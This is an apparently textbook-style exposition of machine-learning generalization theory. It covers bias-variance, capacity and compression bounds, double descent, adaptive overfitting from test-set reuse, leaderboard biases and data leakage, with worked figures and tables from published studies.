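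$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_S(x)-y)^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(\bar f(x)-g(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_S(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

It follows from writing f_S − y as (f_S − f̄) + (f̄ − g) − noise and squaring the sum. The cross terms average to zero because f_S − f̄ and the noise both have mean zero and are independent of each other. The noise term is the noise floor. Squared bias is the error that would remain after averaging over many training sets, and it is large when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Variance measures how much the model changes from one training set to the next.

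In linear regression with d coefficients and n examples, the variance is roughly σ²d/n when n is much larger than d. With 1,000 examples, 10 coefficients add about 1% of the noise variance to the error, and 100 coefficients add about 11%. Extra coefficients usually reduce bias while increasing variance. The sum of the two terms gives the U-shaped curve shown in textbooks, in which error on new cases falls as a model becomes more flexible (less underfitting) and then rises again (more overfitting).

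A developer can't compute the bias-variance decomposition for a real problem, because it requires the true pattern g and training sets that nobody collected. Retraining on resampled data gives only a rough estimate of the variance. The formula is an identity, so it holds for every model, whether or not error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as model complexity increases.

### Capacity bounds

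Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap for a single model that the developer fixed before seeing the data. A trained model doesn't meet that condition, so capacity bounds cover every model the algorithm could have chosen. If there are M of them, the chance that at least one has a gap above ε is at most M times the chance for one model. Setting M·exp(−2nε²) equal to a small failure probability δ gives, for all M models at once and with probability at least 1 − δ,

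$$R(f) - R_S(f) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A guarantee that covers a whole family in this way is called uniform convergence. M appears only inside a logarithm, so the bound grows slowly as the family gets larger. With a million models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 2.9 percentage points.

Most families contain infinitely many functions, so their size must be measured another way. The best-known measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number d such that the family can label some set of d points in every possible yes-or-no way. For straight lines in a plane, d is 3, because lines can separate the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot separate any four points in all sixteen. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap between the error on n training examples and the error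 on new data is at most of order √(d/n).

For a network with a capacity of 1,000,000 trained on 50,000 examples, the limit is √20, or about 4.5. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is useless to the developer, and theorists call it vacuous. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would take 100 million examples. A vacuous bound is not evidence that the network will do badly, because the bound has to hold for even the worst function in the family. One could still hope that training effectively searches only a small, simple part of that family, and that a better measure of capacity would show this.

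### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception image network, with 1,649,402 parameters, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They trained it once on the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one, keeping the architecture, optimizer and optimizer settings the same. Without regularization, both networks reached 100% accuracy on their training sets. On the test images, the network trained on true labels scored 85.75%, while the one trained on random labels scored 9.78%, about as good as guessing. Random labels lengthened training by only a small factor. On ImageNet, with about a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

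Any bound that depends only on the family of functions, the images and the number of examples must give both networks the same limit. The second network had a gap of about 90 points, so the limit must be at least that large, which is useless for the first network, whose gap was 14 points. This rules out VC dimension as an explanation, along with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a family can match random labels on the given inputs and is therefore close to its maximum here. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if the network could represent only simple functions, it should have failed to fit the random labels, and its error would have been high on the training set too.

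Regularization doesn't explain the difference either. On the true labels, adding weight decay and randomly cropped copies of the images raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%, so the network generalized fairly well without them. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples with d input numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so about 103,000 parameters would be enough to fit any labels for them, a sixteenth of the number in their Inception network.

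### Double descent and grokking

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed that error on new data often falls again once a model grows past the size at which it can just fit its training data exactly. The textbook curve predicts high error at that size and higher error beyond it. They named the pattern double descent, and Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues (2020) then found it in modern networks. They trained versions of the image network ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs, with 15% of the training labels deliberately wrong (described in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, 2024). Test error fell, rose and fell again as the network grew, and also as training went on.

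Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) holds the number of coefficients d fixed and varies the number of examples n. If several settings of the coefficients fit the data perfectly, the algorithm takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. For independent, normally distributed inputs with variance 1, the expected error above the noise floor is

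$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\ \ \text{if } n > d+1, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2 n}{d-n-1} + \Big(1-\frac{n}{d}\Big)\lVert\beta\rVert^2\ \ \text{if } n < d-1,$$

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true coefficients. With d = 100, σ² = 1 and ‖β‖² = 1, the results are as follows.

| Training examples | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error above the floor | 1.5 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

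Going from 50 examples to 90 makes the model almost seven times worse by this measure. When n is close to d, the fit has little freedom, and the algorithm needs very large coefficients to match the noise. With far fewer examples than coefficients, many settings fit perfectly, and the algorithm can choose one with modest coefficients. The bias–variance decomposition holds in every column, but the assumption that variance must keep growing with the number of parameters was wrong.

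Double descent is well known but has limited practical importance. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), Nakkiran and colleagues found it most prominent with noisy labels, and early stopping weakens it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally doesn't appear when developers scale up language models, and that parameter count, the horizontal axis in double descent plots, may be a poor measure of complexity.

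Grokking is a similar surprise that appears over the course of training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to complete tables of arithmetic operations. In their best-known example, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted that half in under a thousand steps, then showed almost no sign of generalizing for a long time, and got nearly all of the other half right only after close to a million steps. Networks trained on less data needed more steps to generalize.

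Later work made grokking look less unusual. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, removed it from the arithmetic tasks, and traced it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the parameters. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it even in linear regression. A capacity bound can't describe grokking, because the family of functions and the training set stay the same throughout training.

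### The search for a better measure

Theorists have proposed many other quantities that might track the gap, such as the size of the parameters or the flatness of the loss around them. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 of these measures on over 10,000 image networks, systematically varying common training settings. Some measures were promising and others failed surprisingly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) then tested whether each of 24 related measures worked in every experimental setting instead of on average. Each measure got the direction of change wrong every time in at least one setting. Some were quite reliable within a single dataset of house numbers, but a developer with a new problem cannot know in advance whether a measure will work there.

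Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in 2019 that no refinement of uniform convergence may be enough, even one restricted to the models that training would actually produce. In one of their examples, a network learns to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, and it makes few mistakes on new random points. Moving every training point onto the other sphere and swapping its label gives a correctly labelled dataset that was just as likely to turn up as the original, yet the network gets nearly all of it wrong. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for any pairing of a typical dataset with a model trained on such a dataset, including this one. It must therefore allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points, because the network's error is near 100% on the altered dataset and near zero on new points.

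The argument is convincing for the constructed problems, but it doesn't show that every practical network behaves this way. A useful bound may still be possible for a simplified copy of the network, though the copy's errors may differ from the original's.

### Bounds from compression

The best reply on behalf of theory is that the classical bounds measure the wrong thing. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a huge family of functions is harmless if training prefers simple members of it, and that mathematics for this case has existed for decades. The finite-family bound gives each of the M models an equal share of the failure probability δ. Nothing requires equal shares. A developer can fix in advance a code that represents models as strings of bits, with no string forming the start of another, and give a model with an L-bit code the share 2^(−L)·δ.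 The shares then add up to at most δ, and the bound becomes

$$R(f) \;\le\; R_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound depends on how short a file can reproduce the trained model, not on how many parameters the model has. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from single models to probability distributions over models. They replace file length with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a distribution chosen after training and one fixed beforehand.

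This kind of bound can tell Zhang's two networks apart. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes contains all the information in those labels, so on average its code needs at least 166,000 bits. The limit on its gap is then 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for a model that learned nothing. A network trained on true labels might have a much shorter code. The requirement is severe, though. In this simple form, limiting the gap to 10 points with 50,000 examples takes a code of about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. (Tighter versions allow longer codes when training error is low.)

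Wilson cites a network with millions of parameters whose error on CIFAR-10 is provably at most 16.6%, with 95% confidence. He also reproduces the supposedly mysterious behaviour of neural networks in simple models. A polynomial of degree 150, with heavier penalties on higher powers, fits smooth data smoothly and can still fit pure noise exactly. Double descent also appears in linear models, and physicists had described it by 1989.

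This shows that the random-label result and double descent don't contradict theory in general. But the developer has to train the network and compress it before calculating the bound, so the bound can't be used to predict in advance which networks will generalize. As Wilson says, it is still an open question why larger networks should end up simpler.

### Compression bounds for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, proved the first limits on language models' error on new data that are better than random guessing. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in a restricted form that compresses well, and proved that it picks the wrong next token at most 96.41% of the time. Random guessing is wrong 99.99% of the time. The proven limit on the model's loss was 12.12 bits per token, while its measured loss on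 validation text was 10.53, and it wrote ungrammatical text. An ordinary GPT-2 had a much lower validation loss of 4.35 bits, but its proven limit was 70.76, far worse than the 15.62 for random guessing.

The limits have improved quickly. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of whole documents as data points, which made the sample size n far larger. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, stored at 2 bits per parameter, the limit on next-token error was 47.50%. This limit applies only to contexts that appear in the dataset, with the next token drawn afresh, so it guarantees nothing about new contexts. The 70-billion-parameter version fits the text better, but its limit was worse, at 58.26%, because its file is larger.

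*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between training loss and loss on new data for models that grow along with their data, as the Chinchilla rule recommends. The bound shrinks as models grow, because their loss varies less from token to token and they lose less when compressed. For a typical model with a training loss of about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the gap is at most about 1.8 nats. A model with a training perplexity of 7 is therefore guaranteed a perplexity of about 45 or less on new data. That is far better than guessing among 50,000 tokens, but well above the real figure for a model that sees each text once, since its actual gap is close to zero.

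*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the shortest codes so far. A "student" model generates candidate texts, a "teacher" trained on real data selects which ones the student learns from, and the code records only the selections. The selections take few bits to record when the two models nearly agree. Anyone with the code, the initial student and the same random numbers could replay the training and recover the final student. The code is about 1 bit per parameter for models trained at the Chinchilla ratio, and among models with equal loss, larger ones have shorter codes. This is good evidence that parameter counts overstate complexity.

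Qiu and colleagues also applied their bound to repeated data. For a model trained on 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one epoch and then rose. The rise agrees with experiments on repeated text, but it starts too early, since Muennighoff and colleagues found that four epochs were almost as useful as fresh data. Part of the rise comes from the method itself, because the code gets longer with every training step, even when the model loses information.

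Other researchers have extended compression bounds beyond pre-training. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) covers optimised prompts, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

### Predicting error and measuring it

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) make the most practical comparison with held-out testing in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They adapted existing safety classifiers, which decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, to new datasets. Because the original classifier is fixed in advance, they had to encode only the change, and the smallest change to an 8-billion-parameter model took 80 bits. The table gives their results for a 1-billion-parameter classifier. The last column gives the one-sided 95% margin from Hoeffding's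 inequality if a developer held out 10% of the same examples.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Test error | PAC-Bayes limit | Limit minus test error | Margin from holding out 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 20.4% | 39.4% | 19.0 points | 13.8 points |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 16.4% | 29.7% | 13.3 points | 10.6 points |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 28.7% | 31.6% | 2.9 points | 2.3 points |
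| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 21.3% | 22.6% | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |

A plain held-out set gives the smaller margin in every row, but it leaves 10% fewer examples for training. Lamb and colleagues made a similar comparison with a tighter held-out bound. PAC-Bayes was better when they held out very little data, but the held-out bound was better once they held out about 10% of the two smallest datasets, or 1% of Aegis. Their PAC-Bayes bound is therefore most useful where labels are so scarce that even 80 examples can't be spared for testing. It also requires that the original classifier was not trained on the examples, which is hard to check for public datasets.

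Held-out testing is an application of theory. Setting L to zero in the compression bound leaves Hoeffding's one-sided margin. The bound for a test set needs no complexity term because the test set had no influence on which model the developer chose. Predicting error from the training procedure means allowing for every model that training might have produced, whereas testing measures the error of the model it did produce. For someone who only wants to know that error, testing usually takes less effort and gives a tighter bound.

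Theory can still do several things that a test can't. It gives the number of test cases needed for a chosen margin before anyone collects data. It can also help explain a result. Lamb and colleagues point out that a held-out bound is the same for a change of a thousand bits and one of a million bits if their measured errors are equal, so it can't show whether simplicity helped. A proof also makes its assumptions explicit. All the bounds here except the token-level ones assume independent examples from the same source as future cases, so none of them would reveal training-data bias. Lamb and colleagues say that their guarantee no longer holds if the chatbot, its instructions or the kinds of questions it receives change.

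The finite-family bound also applies to the test set when a developer lists M models in advance and picks the one with the lowest test error. With 10,000 test cases, even a million candidates loosen the bound only a little. But the bound requires the list to be complete before anyone sees a score, and developers usually design the next model after seeing how the last one did.

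## What repeated use does to a test set

Once a developer has changed a model because of its test score, later scores on the same test set tend to be too high. This is called adaptive overfitting. In the worst case, a few thousand tests can make a useless model look good. But researchers have found far less adaptive overfitting in heavily used benchmarks and competitions than is theoretically possible.

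### How scores give away the labels

Each score reveals a little about the hidden labels. If a program answers 10,000 yes-or-no test questions by flipping coins, it should get 50% right, but chance typically moves the score by half a percentage point, so it may well get 50.5%. Anyone who sees that score learns that the program's answers match the hidden labels slightly more often than new coin flips would on average, but not which answers are correct.

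Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* how a contestant could use this to cheat. The contestant submits many sets of random answers, throws away those that score below 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among the rest. Every remaining set has a tiny advantage on this test set, and voting adds the advantages together. After 1,000 submissions, the vote should score about 57%. The answers aren't based on the content of the questions, so the method would do no better than chance on new ones.

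No serious developer works like this, but ordinary development is similar. People try many small changes, keep the ones that raise the test score, and build the next model on them. Some of these changes are real improvements, but others just happened to suit these particular test cases, and developers can't tell which are which from the score alone. Developers who use a test set this way are using it as a validation set.

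### Models fixed in advance and models chosen along the way

For k models that the developer lists before seeing any score, the finite-family bound (counting errors in both directions) gives a 95% margin that covers all of them at once:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 test cases, the margin is 1.4 points for one model and 2.3 points for 1,000 models.

The calculation changes if each model may depend on earlier scores. A score on n cases can take n + 1 different values, and the developer might react differently to each. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) therefore counts up to (n + 1)^(k−1) different models that the developer might be testing by round k. A guarantee has to cover all of them. The logarithm of that number is about k·ln n, so the guaranteed margin grows as √(k/n), up to a logarithmic factor, instead of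 √(ln k / n).

The table compares the two situations for a test set of 10,000 cases. The last column gives the expected result of the coin-flip method, which shows that errors of order √(k/n) can happen.

| Models tested | 95% margin, all fixed in advance | 95% margin, each may depend on earlier scores | Points gained by voting on coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±2.0 points | ±21 points | 2 |
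| 1,000 | ±2.3 points | ±68 points | 7 |
| 10,000 | ±2.5 points | no useful limit | 21 |

In the coin-flip method, the contestant can choose every submission in advance except the last, which depends on all the earlier scores. That one submission is enough to break the guarantee.

### Finding patterns in random labels

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed the same effect in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using a procedure that many analysts would consider careful. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 numerical attributes and a label of +1 or −1. The attributes and labels were random and unrelated, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. Half the examples formed the training set and the other half formed the held-out set.

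The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, then checked whether each correlation had the same sign in the held-out set and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. From the attributes that passed, the analyst took the 500 with the strongest training correlations and combined their votes to predict the label. This classifier scored over 63% on both the training and held-out sets, but about 50% on fresh data.

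The check on the held-out set, meant as a safeguard, caused the problem. About 5% of useless attributes pass it by luck, or about 500 out of 10,000. Those 500 all happen to correlate with the held-out labels in the direction the analyst needs, so the held-out set can no longer fairly test a classifier built from them. Comparing training and held-out error, as is usual, would not have revealed the problem, because the two agreed. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation would not help if the analyst used the same data to check the attributes and to score the final classifier.

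### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets an analyst consult a held-out set many times. The analyst can use the training set freely but can query the held-out set only through the algorithm. Each query is a function φ that gives every example a number between 0 and 1. For instance, φ might be 1 where a model is right and 0 where it is wrong, so that its average is the model's accuracy. The person running the algorithm sets a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. The algorithm then works as follows.

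1. Before the first question, it adds random noise to T to get a working threshold.
2. When a question arrives, it checks the budget. If nothing is left, it refuses to answer.
3. Otherwise, it computes the average of φ on the training set and on the held-out set. It compares the size of the difference with the working threshold plus some fresh noise.
4. If the difference is not above that level, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two averages roughly agree.
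5. If the difference is above that level, it returns the held-out average plus noise, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the working threshold.

(The paper's introduction describes the last step differently, with noise added to the training average. The formal algorithm and the proof use the held-out average, which makes more sense, since the training average is the number that has just turned out to be wrong.)

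The noise gives the algorithm a property called differential privacy, which means that replacing any one held-out example would barely change the probability of any sequence of answers. An analyst who learns so little about individual examples can't overfit to their quirks, however they choose the next question. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of questions that use up budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

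When the analyst used Thresholdout in the random-label experiment, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the held-out set. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. Thresholdout's answers are not exact, however. With T at 0.04, it may return a training accuracy four points away from the held-out accuracy.

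The experiment also used much looser settings than the proof requires. With the proof's constants, answering 10,000 questions to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes more than 8 million held-out examples, even with a budget of one. A developer with that many labelled examples could use a fresh test set of 10,000 for each of 800 decisions. The theorem is still important because it shows that safe reuse is possible in principle, but its guarantee doesn't cover the version that worked in the experiment.

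Blum and Hardt's remedy for competitions, the Ladder, is simpler. The leaderboard shows a contestant a new score, rounded, only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. A score can improve by a fixed margin only a limited number of times, so even thousands of submissions give the contestant little information. The error in the best score shown grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. The drawback is that contestants don't learn how their unsuccessful attempts scored.

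Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a competition on the website Kaggle through a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The ranking barely changed, since those contestants had hardly overfitted. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because a researcher who uses a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one is, in effect, already following the Ladder.

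### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether the reported accuracies were real. They built new test sets for the two most popular benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original instructions as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the same large collection as the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images uploaded to the photo site Flickr around the same time as the originals, and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to confirm the labels, as ImageNet's makers had done.

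Write T and T′ for the old and new test sets, and R and R′ for the population errors on the sources they came from. The difference between a model's two test errors then has three parts:

$$R_T - R_{T'} = \underbrace{(R_T - R)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(R - R')}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(R' - R_{T'})}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

The adaptivity gap is the effect of choosing models by their scores on the old test set. The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images. Sampling error is the luck of the draw in the new set. (Recht and colleagues call this last part the generalization gap, which is a different use of the term from the usual comparison with training error.)

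Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy on old test | Accuracy on new test | Rank on old test | Rank on new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
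| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Sampling error can't explain drops of this size, since it amounts to about one point either way. Adaptive overfitting could, but it should have left a particular pattern. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so they should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones, and some of the apparent progress should have vanished. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. In percentage points, the new accuracies closely followed two straight lines:

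$$\text{CIFAR-10: new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7, \qquad \text{ImageNet: new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2.$$

Each one-point gain on the old test came with a gain of more than one point on the new test, and the models ranked in almost the same order on both.

When accuracies are high, a harder test will by itself produce a slope above 1, because the best models make few errors and so lose less accuracy. The slope is therefore not evidence that tuning on the test set improved the models. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill, and the chance of a right answer is the area under a bell curve up to skill minus difficulty. If all the new images are harder by the same amount (0.45 on that scale), an old accuracy of 85.6% becomes 73.0% and one of 98.4% becomes 95.5%, almost exactly the measured results for the weakest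 and strongest CIFAR-10 models in the table. On this account, harder images are enough to explain the slope of 1.69, and there is no sign that the most recent models had overfitted more than the oldest.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't rule out adaptive overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on the new test by about the same number of points. But they showed that small choices in building the test can change accuracy a great deal. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of Flickr images, all with correct labels. The versions differed only in how many workers had to agree that an image showed the object. Compared with the old test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one version, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the third.

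### Why the new ImageNet images were harder

The main version, which gave the 11.8-point drop, was meant to match the old test in selection frequency, the share of workers who agree with an image's label. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained why it did not. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's selection frequency by asking about ten workers, then chosen new images whose estimates matched those of the old ones. Estimates from so few workers are noisy. Because the Flickr pool contained many poor images, a Flickr image often had a high estimate only because the workers who saw it happened to be more likely than most to agree with its label.

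Engstrom and colleagues compare this to trying to match a pile of trick coins that always land heads by flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as the trick coins, but they are still fair. Believing the test score of the best-scoring model is the same mistake, because selecting on a noisy measurement also selects for luck.

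They then asked 40 workers about each image. The old images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, although the new ones had scored slightly higher in the original measurements. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The slope fell to 1.01 (±0.09).

The correction strengthens the original finding by explaining most of the drop without any adaptive overfitting. At most a few points remain for overfitting and every other difference between the two tests combined. The correction also weakens the finding, because a slope of 1.01 no longer suggests that progress was greater than it looked. The margin of error even allows for mildly diminishing returns, in which a ten-point gain on the old test corresponds to a gain of a little over nine points on the new one.

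### Evidence from 120 competitions

Kaggle's competitions allow a cleaner test because nobody has to rebuild the test set. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. Contestants can adapt only to the public part, and the random split means both parts come from the same distribution. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

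Public and private scores nearly always agreed closely. The busiest competition scored by plain accuracy received 35,247 submissions and showed little sign of overfitting, even among the top 10%. In another, the top submissions did about one point worse on the private part. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had noticeably inflated public scores on average, and all five had a problem with the test. One didn't split its test set randomly, and another drew its roughly 4,000 cases from just seven people. In the other three, one part of the test set had between 90 and 209 cases. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

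There was some adaptive overfitting. In most of the four largest accuracy competitions, the differences between public and private scores were larger than chance alone should produce. They were least consistent with chance among the top 10% of submissions and most consistent with it among teams' first submissions, as one would expect if adaptation were the cause. The statistical test somewhat exaggerates the evidence because it treats submissions as independent when many are near copies. The test sets are also so large that even a tiny effect is detectable.

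Kaggle may also be a favourable case. It picks winners by their private scores, so contestants have a good reason not to tune their models to chance variation in the public ones. A research group that publishes a benchmark score usually faces no second test.

### Why the worst case rarely happens

Mania and colleagues argue that reusing a test set causes little overfitting because the models people test are so similar. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that a typical pair were either both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. When two models fail on the same images, chance raises or lowers their scores together, so picking the higher scorer gains little from luck.

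They then calculated how many models a researcher could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images while keeping every score within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy, with 95% confidence. The limit is about 257,000 models if similarity between them is ignored. Accounting for similarity between pairs of models roughly quadruples that number, and a further assumption about images that every model gets right raises it to about 100 million. All three figures apply only to models fixed in advance. For models chosen along the way, the calculation requires similarity among all the models the developer might have tested, which nobody can observe. The figures therefore don't prove that similarity explains much of the resilience of image benchmarks, though it probably does.

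A different explanation is that a score reveals less about the correct labels when there are many possible ones. With two classes, a wrong guess means the other label is right, but on ImageNet it still leaves 999 possibilities. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that with m classes, an attacker with no prior knowledge of the labels needs at least on the order of m times as many tests to inflate the score by the same amount, as long as the number of tests is not too large. They also tried to overfit to ImageNet on purpose, using a good model to narrow down the candidate labels for each image. Their best attempt gained about three points from 5,000 tests.

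This result is reassuring for ImageNet, since researchers are unlikely to overfit faster by accident than experts who are trying to. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the Kaggle study found a similar lack of overfitting in 40 competitions scored by AUC, a measure normally used for problems with two classes.

The implicit Ladder and the similarity of models would both apply there, and so would a simpler explanation. The worst-case bounds allow for a developer who extracts as much information as possible from every score, but most people change their models for reasons unrelated to the test set and look at the score to see whether the change worked. Recht and colleagues say their experiments offer little evidence for preferring one explanation over another, and this still seems right. Because the explanation is unsettled, nobody can promise the same resilience when an automated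 system runs the search and can use every score in full.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

A leaderboard can mislead even without a fixed test set. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by human votes, using a rating like those in chess. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes it, a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the more helpful one. Because new prompts arrive all the time, contamination (test questions in the training data) is less of a concern than on a fixed benchmark. But a developer can still adapt a model to the formats and subjects popular with the site's users.

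*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries in the period studied. The rating method assumes that the published scores are an unbiased sample, but the highest of several noisy scores is biased upward. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual chess scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

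How much of such a gain is real depends on why the versions score differently. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies that the versions' scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points. If that spread comes from having too few votes, the winner was lucky and its score should fall as more votes arrive. If the versions differ in quality, the company has found a better model, and much of the gain is real. The paper also reports a test on the live site in which submitting several versions gave an advantage even when the underlying models were identical, a gain that can only be luck.

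### Rankings and scores

Hardt, a co-author of several of these studies, argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that a benchmark's ranking of models is more reliable than its scores. The rebuilt tests are strong evidence for this. On very similar images, the best ImageNet model scored more than ten points below its original accuracy of 82.9%, but the ranking of models barely changed.

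There is also a statistical reason. The difference between two models' scores varies less when the models tend to fail on the same cases. If two models are both right or both wrong on 85% of 10,000 cases, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.8 percentage points. If their mistakes were independent and each had an accuracy of about 75%, the margin would be 1.2 points.

Rankings are much less reliable among near ties. Blum and Hardt compared the top submission in their Kaggle competition with each of the next nine. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only two differed significantly from it. The others could easily have ranked differently on another test set.

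The argument also assumes that every entrant's score is inflated by about the same amount. Private testing breaks this assumption, because a company that publishes the best of ten versions benefits more from luck than a rival that submits one. A leaderboard could remove that advantage by scoring the chosen version only on votes cast after the choice.

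## Test data that gets into training

A test can mislead even if the developer looks at the score only once, because information about the test cases may have reached the model during training. Researchers call this leakage, and it usually makes a model look better than it is. With an ordinary dataset, splitting the training and test data correctly prevents most leakage. Leakage is harder to prevent in language models because their developers collect training text from the web, where researchers also publish most benchmarks.

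### Leakage in ordinary datasets

Suppose a hospital has five scans from each of 2,000 patients and puts a random 80% of the scans in the training set. Each test scan then has a 99.8% chance of coming from a patient who also has scans in the training set. The model can score well by recognising patients, which won't help with new ones. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a real case in which a model meant to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images was tested on patients from the training set. The hospital should split by patient instead of by scan, as Bledsoe split his handwriting data by writer.

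The table lists the most common errors and the split that prevents each one.

| Error | Why the score is too high | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate records | The model trained on the test case itself | Remove duplicates before splitting |
| Several records from one person | The model recognises the person | Keep all of a person's records on one side |
| Preprocessing on the full dataset | Filled-in values or chosen features reflect the test cases | Split first, then work out every step from the training set alone |
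| Training on later data than the test data | The model learns from events after the ones it predicts | Train on earlier dates and test on later ones |
| Inputs that give away the outcome | The model reads off the answer | No split helps; remove the input |

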